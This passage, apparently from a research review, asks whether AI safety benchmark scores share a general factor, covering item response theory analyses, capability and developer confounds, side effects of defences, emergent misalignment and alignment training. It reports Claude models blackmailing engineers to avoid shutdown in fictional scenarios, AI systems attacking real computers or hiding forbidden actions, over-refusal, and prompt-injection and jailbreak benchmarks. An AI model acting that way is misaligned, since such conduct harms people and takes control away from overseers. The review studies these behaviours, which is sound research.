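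The study did not remove capability before the analysis, but it did compare models' positions on the factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found a correlation of 0.72 among the 19 models that had both. As a rough estimate from the published figures, removing capability would leave 1 − 0.72² = 48% of the variance along the first component, or an eigenvalue of at least 10.7, which is still twice the random level. A general factor would therefore probably survive. With only 19 models, though, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88. At 0.88, the lower bound on the eigenvalue would be only 4.8, which is close to the random level.

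The factor is harder to separate from differences between developers. Anthropic's three models came first, second and fourth in the overall ranking, and Mistral's three came last, with its largest model at the bottom. Differences between developers account for about 85% of the variation in overall scores, compared with about 35% if the models were assigned to developers at random. The factor is thus close to a ranking of developers, as the training view predicts. Petrova and Burden accept that developers may have produced the factor by applying similar training to many objectives.

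The grading could also have contributed, because one model graded all 37 behaviours and a consistent bias in its grading could make their scores rise together. Petrova and Burden found negligible favouritism towards Claude models, but that check would not detect a judge whose overall impression of an answer affects every grade.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

A larger study found no single factor. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave 192 models more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory is the family of methods from educational testing behind the earlier formula, which gave each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The version they used adds a discrimination a, or how sharply a question separates stronger from weaker test-takers:

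P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

"Ability" here means only the tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards. For example, two questions might both have a difficulty of 0, but one has a discrimination of 0.5 and the other 2. A model with an ability of 1 has a 62% chance of passing the first question and an 88% chance of passing the second. A model with an ability of −1 has chances of 38% and 12%. The second question counts for more in the ability estimate because it separates the two models much better.

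These methods come from tests with thousands of human test-takers, and Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that data from AI benchmarks often look quite different. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted the formula separately to each half of their set of models. The 25 HarmBench questions with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other. Adding a statistical assumption that makes extreme estimates less extreme raised this to 76%.

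Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores, using one ability estimate per safety benchmark. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fit poorly, with an error measure of 0.32, where anything below 0.06 counts as a close fit. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The statistical criteria disagreed on whether to keep two or three, so they regard it as firmly established only that at least two are needed. By contrast, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found no support for a second factor across capability benchmarks.

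The first of the three factors is refusal strictness. Three tests of refusing harmful requests (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB) lie at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard, a test of avoiding over-refusal, lies at the other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated 0.89 with each other and between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. The same opposition appeared in an analysis of individual questions that allowed only one dimension. How strictly a model refuses requests is therefore the best single summary of these benchmarks. When every benchmark was scored so that higher was better by its own standard, the average correlation between pairs was only 0.10.

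TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer form the truthfulness factor, which is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01). The name "truthfulness" fits only TruthfulQA, since Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Despite the near-zero correlation between the factors, at least one pair of benchmarks, TruthfulQA and AHB, had a strong negative correlation of −0.56.

The third factor, contextual harm, consists of AdvBench and Health-ORSC and correlates 0.65 with refusal strictness. The factor may partly reflect the scoring method, because these are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, in which a program looks for set phrases in the response.

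Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not remove capability from any of these scores. For rejecting a single factor in the unadjusted scores, this hardly matters. If one dimension of capability were all that linked the benchmarks, a single factor would have fitted well. But the omission does matter for the near-zero link between truthfulness and refusal. Suppose that capability correlates 0.6 with truthfulness and −0.4 with refusal strictness. The partial correlation is then

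(0.01 + 0.24) / √((1 − 0.36)(1 − 0.16)) = 0.25 / 0.73 ≈ 0.34

so among equally capable models the stricter ones would be more truthful. If capability instead correlates 0.4 with strictness, the partial correlation is −0.31. Earlier studies found correlations of both signs between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, so neither case is far-fetched.

The study also treats the models as independent, although 36 of the 192 come from Alibaba and 19 from Mistral. The study found 41 pairs of models whose abilities were too similar for a 40-question test to separate on any benchmark. In 24 of these pairs, both models came from the same developer.

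### Agent-safety scores at equal capability

Wang and colleagues did remove capability, but they had too few models to establish a factor. Their main panel consisted of up to 22 models from nine developers, released in 2024 and 2025. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks:

- R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The score used here is the share of harmless records that it recognises as harmless.
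- InjecAgent tests whether an agent ignores malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools.
- AgentHarm measures how little of 44 harmful tasks an agent completes.
- AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but only five models completed it.

Eighteen models had scores on the first three. A second, larger panel had 41 models from 12 developers. Wang and colleagues tested the added models on capability, on jailbreaks, and on blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. They ran R-Judge on only some of the added models and did not run the other three agent-safety benchmarks on any of them.

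To measure capability, they gave every model the same 500 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA and averaged the standardised results. These are the partial rank correlations with three outside tests, based on 19 to 21 models:

| Safety score | Completing harmless tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
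| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The column on harmless tasks is a check on the adjustment. Capability correlated 0.60 with success on these customer-service tasks, so a safety score that still predicted success after the adjustment might contain leftover capability. Wang and colleagues detected no such link. But with so few models, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or higher, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

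The correlation of 0.72 is the only one in the table distinguishable from chance. It fell only to 0.67 when Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with a different model's count of refusals. Missing data could weaken it more. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, and if both had been very safe, the correlation would have been 0.46, with an interval that includes zero.

A general safety factor should also have linked AgentHarm to the blackmail test, but their correlation was just 0.13. The obvious difference is that AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both score compliance with a user's harmful request, whereas no one asks the model to commit blackmail. AgentHarm's correlation with the jailbreak test was 0.59 higher than with the blackmail test, but resampling developers gives an interval of 0.00 to 1.10 for this gap, so it could still be chance. Five of the six correlations between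 safety tests are positive, and the average of all six is 0.27. These results are compatible with either a weak general factor or none.

Wang and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the 18 models' ranks on R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm, MMLU and GPQA. The first eigenvalue was 2.04, below the 2.18 threshold derived from random data, so they kept no factor and made no claim about one. This is weak evidence against a general safety factor, because the analysis included capability instead of removing it and because, with five scores and 18 models, an average correlation below about 0.30 would not reach the threshold.

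The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 with 18. Leaving out one developer at a time still moves the 18-model figure between −0.22 and 0.39. Small panels can therefore produce apparent trade-offs as easily as apparent general factors.

The clearest pattern in the larger panel is that safety differs by developer even after adjusting for capability. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the remaining variation lay between developers, on a scale from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (all of it). The result was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks. For example, o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar capability scores but avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively. Capability, as measured by MMLU and GPQA, doesn't explain that spread.

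The relation between capability and safety also differed between developers. Among Anthropic's five models, the more capable ones tended to avoid blackmail and leaks more often (a correlation of 0.71), while among Mistral's four, every step up in capability came with avoiding them less often (−1.00). Each group is far too small to trust on its own, but if the relation really varies this much, a single line fitted to all models will correct too much for capability in some developers' scores and too little in others'.

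### Refusal across kinds of harm

The results look simpler in studies confined to refusal. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million model responses to harmful prompts in ten languages, covering 18 kinds of harm from theft to self-harm. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above their threshold of 3 for treating the data as one-dimensional. Models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others. On a second collection of prompts, the ratio was 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline.

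They conclude that safety is mainly one-dimensional, but their data support a narrower claim. The study counted only refusals as safe responses. It did not test truthfulness or over-refusal, and it did not adjust for capability. Some of the prompts were harmless, such as one asking how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as benign or open to a benign reading, and a model strict enough to refuse those would have looked safer for it.

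The study also tested only 16 models, from five developers. It counts 61 test-takers because most of the models were run at several settings that control how random the output is. Sixteen of the 61 test-takers are versions of Grok, which gave unsafe responses to between 5.3% and 28.1% of the prompts, depending on the version. No other developer's model exceeded 11.8%. If one developer's models give unsafe responses more often for every kind of harm, that difference could produce much of a dominant first factor.

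Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, questioned whether even refusal is a single trait. They used public results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a leaderboard run at Stanford. On three of its four refusal tests, models gave the safe response more than 90% of the time, which left little variation to analyse, so the researchers focused on HarmBench. Its prompts are direct harmful requests, requests with added context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Abilities on the first two correlated at 0.785. Ability on copyright requests correlated less strongly, at 0.45 with direct requests and 0.60 with contextual ones, probably because reproducing a song's lyrics depends on having memorised them.

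Stewart and colleagues then removed the copyright prompts and tested whether direct and contextual requests still needed separate abilities. They hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them from the rest. Separate abilities gave slightly better predictions in all five attempts, raising the geometric mean of the probabilities the formula assigned to the actual outcomes from about 74.6% to 75.7%. A second dimension is detectable, but one dimension captures nearly all that can be predicted. This result is closer to those of Zhang and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest.

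The second dimension still matters for comparisons between developers. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability and found 13 prompts on which one developer's models did better than the other's. When they matched models on ability for the same type of prompt, only one difference remained. Developers may therefore put more weight on some types of request than on others. The researchers caution that matching within types could also hide real differences, because it uses the same prompts it is meant to check.

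### Safety or willingness to refuse

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, applied a multidimensional form of item response theory to 100 open models and 16 benchmarks, six of reasoning and ten of safety. The method had no information about which benchmarks measured reasoning and which measured safety, yet it repeatedly found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. The table gives the absolute values of some benchmarks' correlations with each dimension.

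| Benchmark | What a high score means | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT | Resisting jailbreaks | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Not relying on stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| MATH | Solving maths problems | 0.70 | 0.41 |

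This is good evidence that something other than reasoning ability makes some models safer on several benchmarks. The figure of 0.41 for MATH shows that the two dimensions are not fully separate, but the correlations of 0.84 and 0.90 are too high for leftover reasoning ability to plausibly explain.

However, "safety" is too broad a name for the second dimension. Six of the ten safety benchmarks mainly test jailbreaks or other harmful requests, and all six correlate with the dimension at 0.84 or more. XSTest, half of which tests over-refusal, correlates much less. None of the benchmarks tests truthfulness or calibration. Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, and that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

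Most of the evidence therefore points to a shared factor of willingness to refuse. This factor appears across kinds of harm and across benchmarks from different research groups. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, it correlates with over-refusal but not with truthfulness, so a developer could raise it by making a model refuse more requests of every kind.

Wang and colleagues found no correlation (−0.01) between AgentHarm scores and over-refusal in 17 models, which suggests that models can avoid harmful tasks without refusing harmless requests. However, nearly all of the models refused at most 15% of the harmless prompts, so there was little over-refusal to correlate with AgentHarm scores.

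Petrova and Burden's results are the main reason not to treat the factor as just refusal. In their scenarios, a model scores well by keeping to an honest assessment under pressure and by accepting correction. Neither is a refusal of a harmful request, yet both rose together with the other behaviours. If that factor is real, it is the best candidate for a general safety factor. But it comes from 24 models and one judge, and it largely separates one developer's models from another's.

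### What existing data could decide

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their models' responses and scores, which an analyst could combine with public capability results to run most of the proper test. The 134 models come from more than 30 developers, compared with eight in *Safetywashing*, so the analyst could compare models within developers and still have many developers to resample.

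Refusal would dominate any analysis of these eight benchmarks, because five of them test it. An analyst should combine those five into one score before removing the effect of capability from that score, TruthfulQA and OR-Bench-Hard. Health-ORSC could be a fourth score if someone regraded its saved responses without string matching. The capability score should come from benchmarks outside this set and include tasks that use tools, which MMLU and GPQA lack.

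If the remaining correlations between refusal, truthfulness and avoiding over-refusal are close to zero, there is no general safety factor in these data, which supports the capability view. A negative correlation between refusal and avoiding over-refusal would mean that strictness is still the main dimension. If all the correlations are positive but vanish when the analyst adds a separate constant for each developer, training choices probably explain them. Only positive correlations that also hold within developers would favour a general safety factor beyond developers' priorities.

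The correlations would be evidence of a general safety factor only if they were larger than leftover capability could explain. TruthfulQA's correlation with capability may be weaker here than the 0.81 in *Safetywashing*, because these models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Less capability would then be left over, and the analyst could calculate how much from the measured correlations.

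The scores from *Pressure Reveals Character* are also public, so an analyst could remove capability and developer averages from them and test whether scores on the 37 behaviours still rise together. About 18 of the 24 models are also on the model list of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, so the analyst could check whether models that behave well under pressure do better on TruthfulQA than others of equal capability. With 18 models, this check would probably detect only a correlation above about 0.6.

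None of these analyses can show that improving one property improves another. A developer can add new refusal and honesty data to the same release, and the two scores will rise together even when only that developer's models are compared.

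## Whether properties that rise together across models also rise together within one model

If robust models also tend to be truthful, a buyer who picks a robust model will probably get a truthful one. But a developer who wants to make a particular model more robust can't rely on this correlation to predict how its truthfulness will change. Training that makes the model more robust can make it less truthful, even when the two properties rise together across models.

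### How trade-offs can add up to a positive correlation

Suppose a developer trains models of three sizes and makes three versions of each, with increasing emphasis on robustness. Each pair of numbers gives the robustness score first and the truthfulness score second.

| Size | Low emphasis | Medium emphasis | High emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | (20, 40) | (30, 30) | (40, 20) |
| Medium | (45, 65) | (55, 55) | (65, 45) |
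| Large | (70, 90) | (80, 80) | (90, 70) |

Among models of the same size, a model that scores ten points higher on robustness scores ten points lower on truthfulness, so the correlation is −1. Across all nine models the correlation is +0.72, because each step up in size raises the average of each score by 25 points. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and the earlier example of developers A and B was another case.

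The pooled figure is a weighted average. Differences between sizes account for 86% of the variance in each score, and the averages for the three sizes correlate perfectly. Differences within sizes account for the other 14%. This gives

pooled correlation = 0.86 × 1 + 0.14 × (−1) = 0.72

The correlation across models stays positive as long as size accounts for more than half of the variance. A sample that ranges from very small to very large models can therefore hide even a perfect trade-off between the two properties.

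Controlling for size reveals the trade-off in this example. Each safety score correlates 0.93 with size, and the partial correlation between the two scores is exactly −1. But if the analyst has only a capability score that correlates 0.9 with size, and its errors are unrelated to the two safety scores, the partial correlation is +0.09. The analyst would conclude that the two properties are barely related.

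The trade-off is also invisible if the developer releases only the medium-emphasis version of each size. The three released models would then score (30, 30), (55, 55) and (80, 80). No adjustment could recover the trade-off from those scores, because they cover only one version of each size.

### Language ability and attacks in ten languages

A similar problem appears in real data when researchers test the same models under several conditions. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in ten countries, with one language per country. One part of the benchmark uses jailbreaks based on local crimes and conflicts, such as fraud involving South Korea's lump-sum housing deposits. Another part tests cultural sensitivity, or whether a model notices a local taboo hidden in an ordinary request. The researchers also gave every model the same 500 general-knowledge questions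 in each language.

Across the 100 combinations of model and language, accuracy on these questions correlated at −0.47 with attack success rate and +0.84 with cultural sensitivity, so stronger language ability seemed to go with better safety of both kinds. Choi and colleagues then removed the averages for each model and each language. For example, attacks succeeded on average 47.1% of the time against GPT-5.4, 52.8% of the time in Korean, and 44.8% of the time overall. The expected rate for GPT-5.4 in Korean is 47.1 + 52.8 − 44.8 = 55.1%. The actual rate was 45.3%, so the adjusted value is −9.8 points.

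After this adjustment, the correlation was −0.03 with attack success and +0.23 with cultural sensitivity. A model that was stronger in a language than its own average and the language's average would predict was no harder to attack in that language. Most of the original −0.47 correlation came from differences between models, which also differ in how their developers trained them.

The adjusted figures don't rule out an effect of language ability. With 500 questions, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, while average accuracy across the ten languages ranged only from 84.4% to 89.2%. Once the averages are removed, much of the remaining variation may be noise, which pulls correlations towards zero. The correlation of −0.03 has a rough 95% interval of −0.25 to 0.19.

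Across the ten models, attack success and cultural sensitivity had a correlation of −0.74, so models that resisted attacks tended to notice taboos. Among the seven models whose weights are not public, the correlation was −0.27, though with so few models the true value could be anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive. Within a single model, the correlation across countries was −0.63 for Grok 4.20 but +0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini tended to be easier to attack in the countries whose taboos it recognised best.

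The benchmark also covers 27 models built for particular countries, including CroissantLLM, a small French-English model. CroissantLLM gave unsafe responses to only 8.0% of attacks, but 62.9% of its responses were irrelevant or incoherent. Better French might make this model more likely to carry out harmful requests, even though models with better language skills are safer on average.

### Side effects of defences

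Meng, Cong and colleagues (*One Risk Down, Another Up*, 2025) used a method they call CrossRiskEval to measure how reducing one risk in a model affects its other risks. They studied 32 models that had each received a defence, a change meant to reduce one kind of risk. They trained 18 of these themselves by applying six defences to each of three base models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The defences' inventors had released the other 14.

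The researchers compared each defended model with its base model on risks that the defence did not target. The nine measures covered safety (such as compliance with harmful requests), fairness (such as agreement with stereotypes) and privacy (such as revealing memorised email addresses). They calculated

relative change = (risk after − risk before) / risk before

For example, applying a privacy defence called NPO to Llama 3.2 1B raised the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse from 37.1% to 50.2%, a relative increase of 35%. When a defence causes a statistically significant change in a risk it does not target, Meng and colleagues call a rise a conflict and a fall a synergy. They excluded small changes in risks that started near zero.

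Of the 166 remaining comparisons, 77.1% showed a significant side effect. There were 83 conflicts and 45 synergies, but nearly all of that imbalance comes from the released models, which had 41 conflicts and 8 synergies. The models that the researchers trained themselves had 42 conflicts and 37 synergies:

| Defence meant to improve | Effect measured on | Conflicts | Synergies |
|---|---|---|---|
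| Safety | Fairness | 2 | 8 |
| Safety | Privacy | 7 | 9 |
| Fairness | Safety | 8 | 6 |
| Fairness | Privacy | 14 | 2 |
| Privacy | Safety | 6 | 6 |
| Privacy | Fairness | 5 | 6 |

In the experiments, fairness defences usually harmed privacy, but privacy defences had mixed effects on fairness. A correlation between fairness and privacy cannot capture this difference because it is the same in both directions.

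The most consistent synergy was between safety training and one measure of fairness. All six safety-trained models in the controlled tests agreed with stereotyped sentences 17% to 61% less often than before. Two of the five released models with safety defences also improved, but agreement rose by 57% in a third and by 156% in a fourth. The measure counts only explicit agreement, so a model that has learned to refuse more often could score better without being less biased.

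Loss of capability doesn't seem to explain the side effects in the controlled tests. Accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. For four cases in which a defence had increased another risk, Meng and colleagues also checked whether any further training would have had the same effect. They trained copies of the base models on school maths problems, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps as the defence.

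| Base model and defence | Risk that rose | Change after defence | Change after maths training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, privacy (NPO) | Complying with harmful requests | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fairness (Unbias) | Poor judgement about privacy | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fairness (Unbias) | Poor judgement about privacy | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, fairness (Task Vector) | Complying with harmful requests | +56.3% | +19.9% |

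The defences therefore had effects beyond those of ordinary training, although in two cases the maths training alone produced about a third of the increase. The researchers picked these cases because the side effects were harmful, so the controls provide little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce the synergies.

The significance tests behind the 77.1% figure compare five runs of the same trained model, with its answers sampled randomly each time. They do not account for randomness in training, so a second model trained with the same defence might have different side effects. The tests also count some changes of less than 3% as significant.

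Results also depended on the defence and the test. On Llama 3.2 1B, the privacy defence NPO raised compliance with harmful requests by 35%, while RMU, another privacy defence, lowered it by 8%. A safety defence made the same model 31% less likely to answer direct requests for private information, but 13% more likely to reveal memorised email addresses under an extraction attack. An analyst who ran only the direct-request test would have reported a synergy between safety and privacy.

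At least part of the trade-off came from the training method and was not inherent in the two properties. Meng and colleagues searched for neurons, the individual units inside the models, whose activity lowered one risk while raising the other. They then repeated the defence training with the weights of those neurons frozen. For NPO on Llama 3.2 1B, freezing 83 neurons cut the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 50.2% to 41.9%, while the model still met its privacy target. Across five cases, freezing removed between 35% and 196% of the increase in risk; a figure above 100% means the risk fell below its original level.

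### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones can trade off or improve together, depending on what training changes. Suppose a model refuses any request whose apparent harmfulness exceeds a threshold, and that apparent harmfulness averages 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

| Change to the model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
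|---|---|---|
| None (threshold of 1) | 84% | 16% |
| Threshold lowered to 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| Averages moved 3 apart, threshold of 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

Lowering the threshold makes the model stricter with both kinds of request. Moving the averages apart makes the model better at telling them apart, so both scores can improve.

In controlled tests by Meng and colleagues, fairness and privacy defences seemed to shift the threshold for refusing requests. All 12 defences moved the risk of failing to refuse harmful requests and the risk of refusing harmless ones in opposite directions, though some of the changes were too small to be significant. For example, the fairness defence Task Vector made Gemma 2 2B fail to refuse harmful requests 56% more often and refuse harmless ones 13% less often.

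In the nine released models with fairness or privacy defences, failures to refuse harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones always moved in the same direction, and in eight of the models both became more common. The larger of two models treated with a fairness defence called DAMA failed to refuse harmful requests 62% more often and refused harmless ones 16% more often. A change in strictness alone can't increase both, so these models seem to have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

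If more capable models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, both scores could improve with model size even though each model still faces a trade-off between them, as in the nine-model example. But earlier studies found correlations of about −0.4 between the two properties across models, so differences in how strictly models refuse seem to outweigh any shared benefit of capability.

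### An early study of preference training

An older experiment found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, had opposite effects on two properties that seem to go together across models. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained three Pythia models and Llama 7B with two versions of RLHF, using about 100,000 examples from a public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They tested the models before and after training.

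On average, the models became 31% less likely to miss that an action was morally wrong. But they chose the true answer on TruthfulQA 25% less often, leaked private information 12% more often, and agreed with stereotypes 150% more often. The toxicity of their language hardly changed.

In the *Safetywashing* sample, capability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.67 between TruthfulQA and ETHICS, the source of the moral questions. Here the same training improved moral judgement but worsened truthfulness. A developer who relied on the correlation across models would have expected both to improve.

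Some of the contrast between properties may come from how the questions were worded. Every action in the moral test was wrong, and the correct answer was to agree that the action was against human morality. In the stereotype test, agreeing was the wrong answer. A model that only learned to say yes more often would improve on the moral test and get worse on the stereotype test. The researchers suggest that the training made models more inclined to agree with users. That tendency can't explain the results on TruthfulQA, where models chose among four or five answers.

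The study is now mainly of historical interest because none of its models had more than 7 billion parameters, and developers have since added training data aimed at particular safety properties. It still shows that training on general preferences can change safety properties in different directions, even though all the models received the same kind of data.

### Harmful training that spreads

The best-known evidence that properties can move together within a model is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on a much wider range of questions. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful advice unrelated to programming. Differences between developers or model sizes can't explain the change, because the comparison is between the same model before and after a single round of training.

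Training a model on harmful examples worsens its answers to some questions more than others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each test question was to the average harmful training example in the base model's internal representations. The trained model's answers tended to be worse on closer questions, and the rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The format of the training data also made a large difference.

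In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the effect was broad but uneven. They could use a model's internal activity on particular questions before the harmful training to predict its scores on those questions afterward. They also varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset, but found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

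Together, these results suggest that the effects of training spread to situations the model already represents as similar, rather than that a general safety factor raises or lowers every property at once. Li, Dai and colleagues also found no general direction of misalignment, that is, no pattern of internal activity that produces bad behaviour in one trained model and still does so when transferred to another.

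The spread of damage also does not prove that improvements spread equally well. One harmful dataset may be enough to disrupt behaviour that took extensive training to establish. Separate experiments are needed to test whether good behaviour generalises.

### Training that improves behaviour more widely

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, ran such experiments at Anthropic because its Claude 4 models, in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

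| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Average rate of harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of those examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data resembled the test least, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, whereas in the test the AI had to act. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate of harmful choices was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave and why.

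They then ran an automated assessment covering a much wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall, while training on examples close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on this assessment. Two training methods can therefore lower the same score to about 1% and have very different effects on other behaviour. Whether improving one property improves another may depend on how a developer brings about the first improvement.

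In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits also lasted through later reinforcement learning. General capability is unlikely to explain gains from a few million words of ethical advice, but the gains do not prove that one property improved another, because the constitution covers many traits and training based on it may have improved each of them separately.

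Other results show that the effect of a given stage of training depends heavily on the rest of a model's training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models generalised from it to different values. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Compared with training on those documents, training on documents about aligned AIs made little difference to results on realistic tests of chat and agents.

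The two studies may disagree because their later training differed. After training on the documents, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that itself rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI used training in reasoning. The documents and models also differed, so the studies do not directly contradict each other. Still, OpenAI's result suggests that a benefit from documents alone may not last.

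Anthropic's researchers have since sounded less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but the post also cites recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. By the time of the post, Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

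The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on examples close to the test generalised badly. Their successful methods worked on a finite set of tests, and they warned that other situations could still bring out harmful behaviour. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour was partly tied to a particular character.

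Training can also reduce alignment failures one at a time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, while largely preserving the model's general capability. Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

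These results count against the idea that scores on such benchmarks can improve only through general capability. They are weaker evidence of synergy between safety properties, because a method that reduces deception on a new test does not necessarily reduce sycophancy. The agents had to preserve only a fixed set of capabilities, so their methods may have harmed other capabilities.

### Pairs with experimental support

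Zheng and colleagues found the best-supported synergy, between following an instruction hierarchy and resisting jailbreaks, although some over-refusal may have contributed to the result. The link is plausible because many jailbreaks are requests to ignore a rule that should take precedence.

There is also good evidence that training a model to give thoughtful ethical advice can make it less likely to choose blackmail or sabotage, at least in Claude models. The evidence that safety training reduces agreement with stereotypes is weaker. Agreement fell in every controlled test by Meng and colleagues but not in all the released models, and general preference training increased it in the 2024 study.

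The clearest experimental evidence of a conflict is between fairness and privacy, but only when the training targets fairness. Most controlled changes produced a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and avoiding over-refusal, although distinguishing harmful from harmless requests more accurately could improve both.

None of these experiments tested whether training a language model to be more robust also makes it more truthful or better calibrated. The longest record of experiments on how robustness training affects other properties comes from adversarial training of image models.

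## What adversarial training does to other properties at a fixed model size

Adversarial training makes a model robust by training it to answer correctly under attack. Researchers can train two networks of the same architecture and size, one with attacks and one without, and see what else differs. They have done this with image classifiers for years, so robustness is the best-studied case of deliberately changing one safety property.

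### One training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, and L the loss, which is high when the network is wrong. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. Often the attacker may change every colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. This limit, ε, is the attack strength.

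Each training step solves the inner problem approximately and then takes one step on the outer one:

1. **Attack.** For each image in a small batch, the algorithm computes how the loss depends on every pixel. It moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has left the allowed range. It repeats this several times.
2. **Update.** The algorithm computes the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower it.

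*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives the update as θ ← θ − η × (average gradient of L at x + δ*), where η is the learning rate and δ* is the change to x that the attack finds. This is ordinary training except for δ*, but with ten rounds of attack, each step needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

If the loss is low for every input change covered by the training objective, no attack limited to those changes can succeed. The objective doesn't guarantee robustness to other attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. At a fixed size, a network trained for robustness therefore has less capacity left to learn other things.

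### Ordinary accuracy

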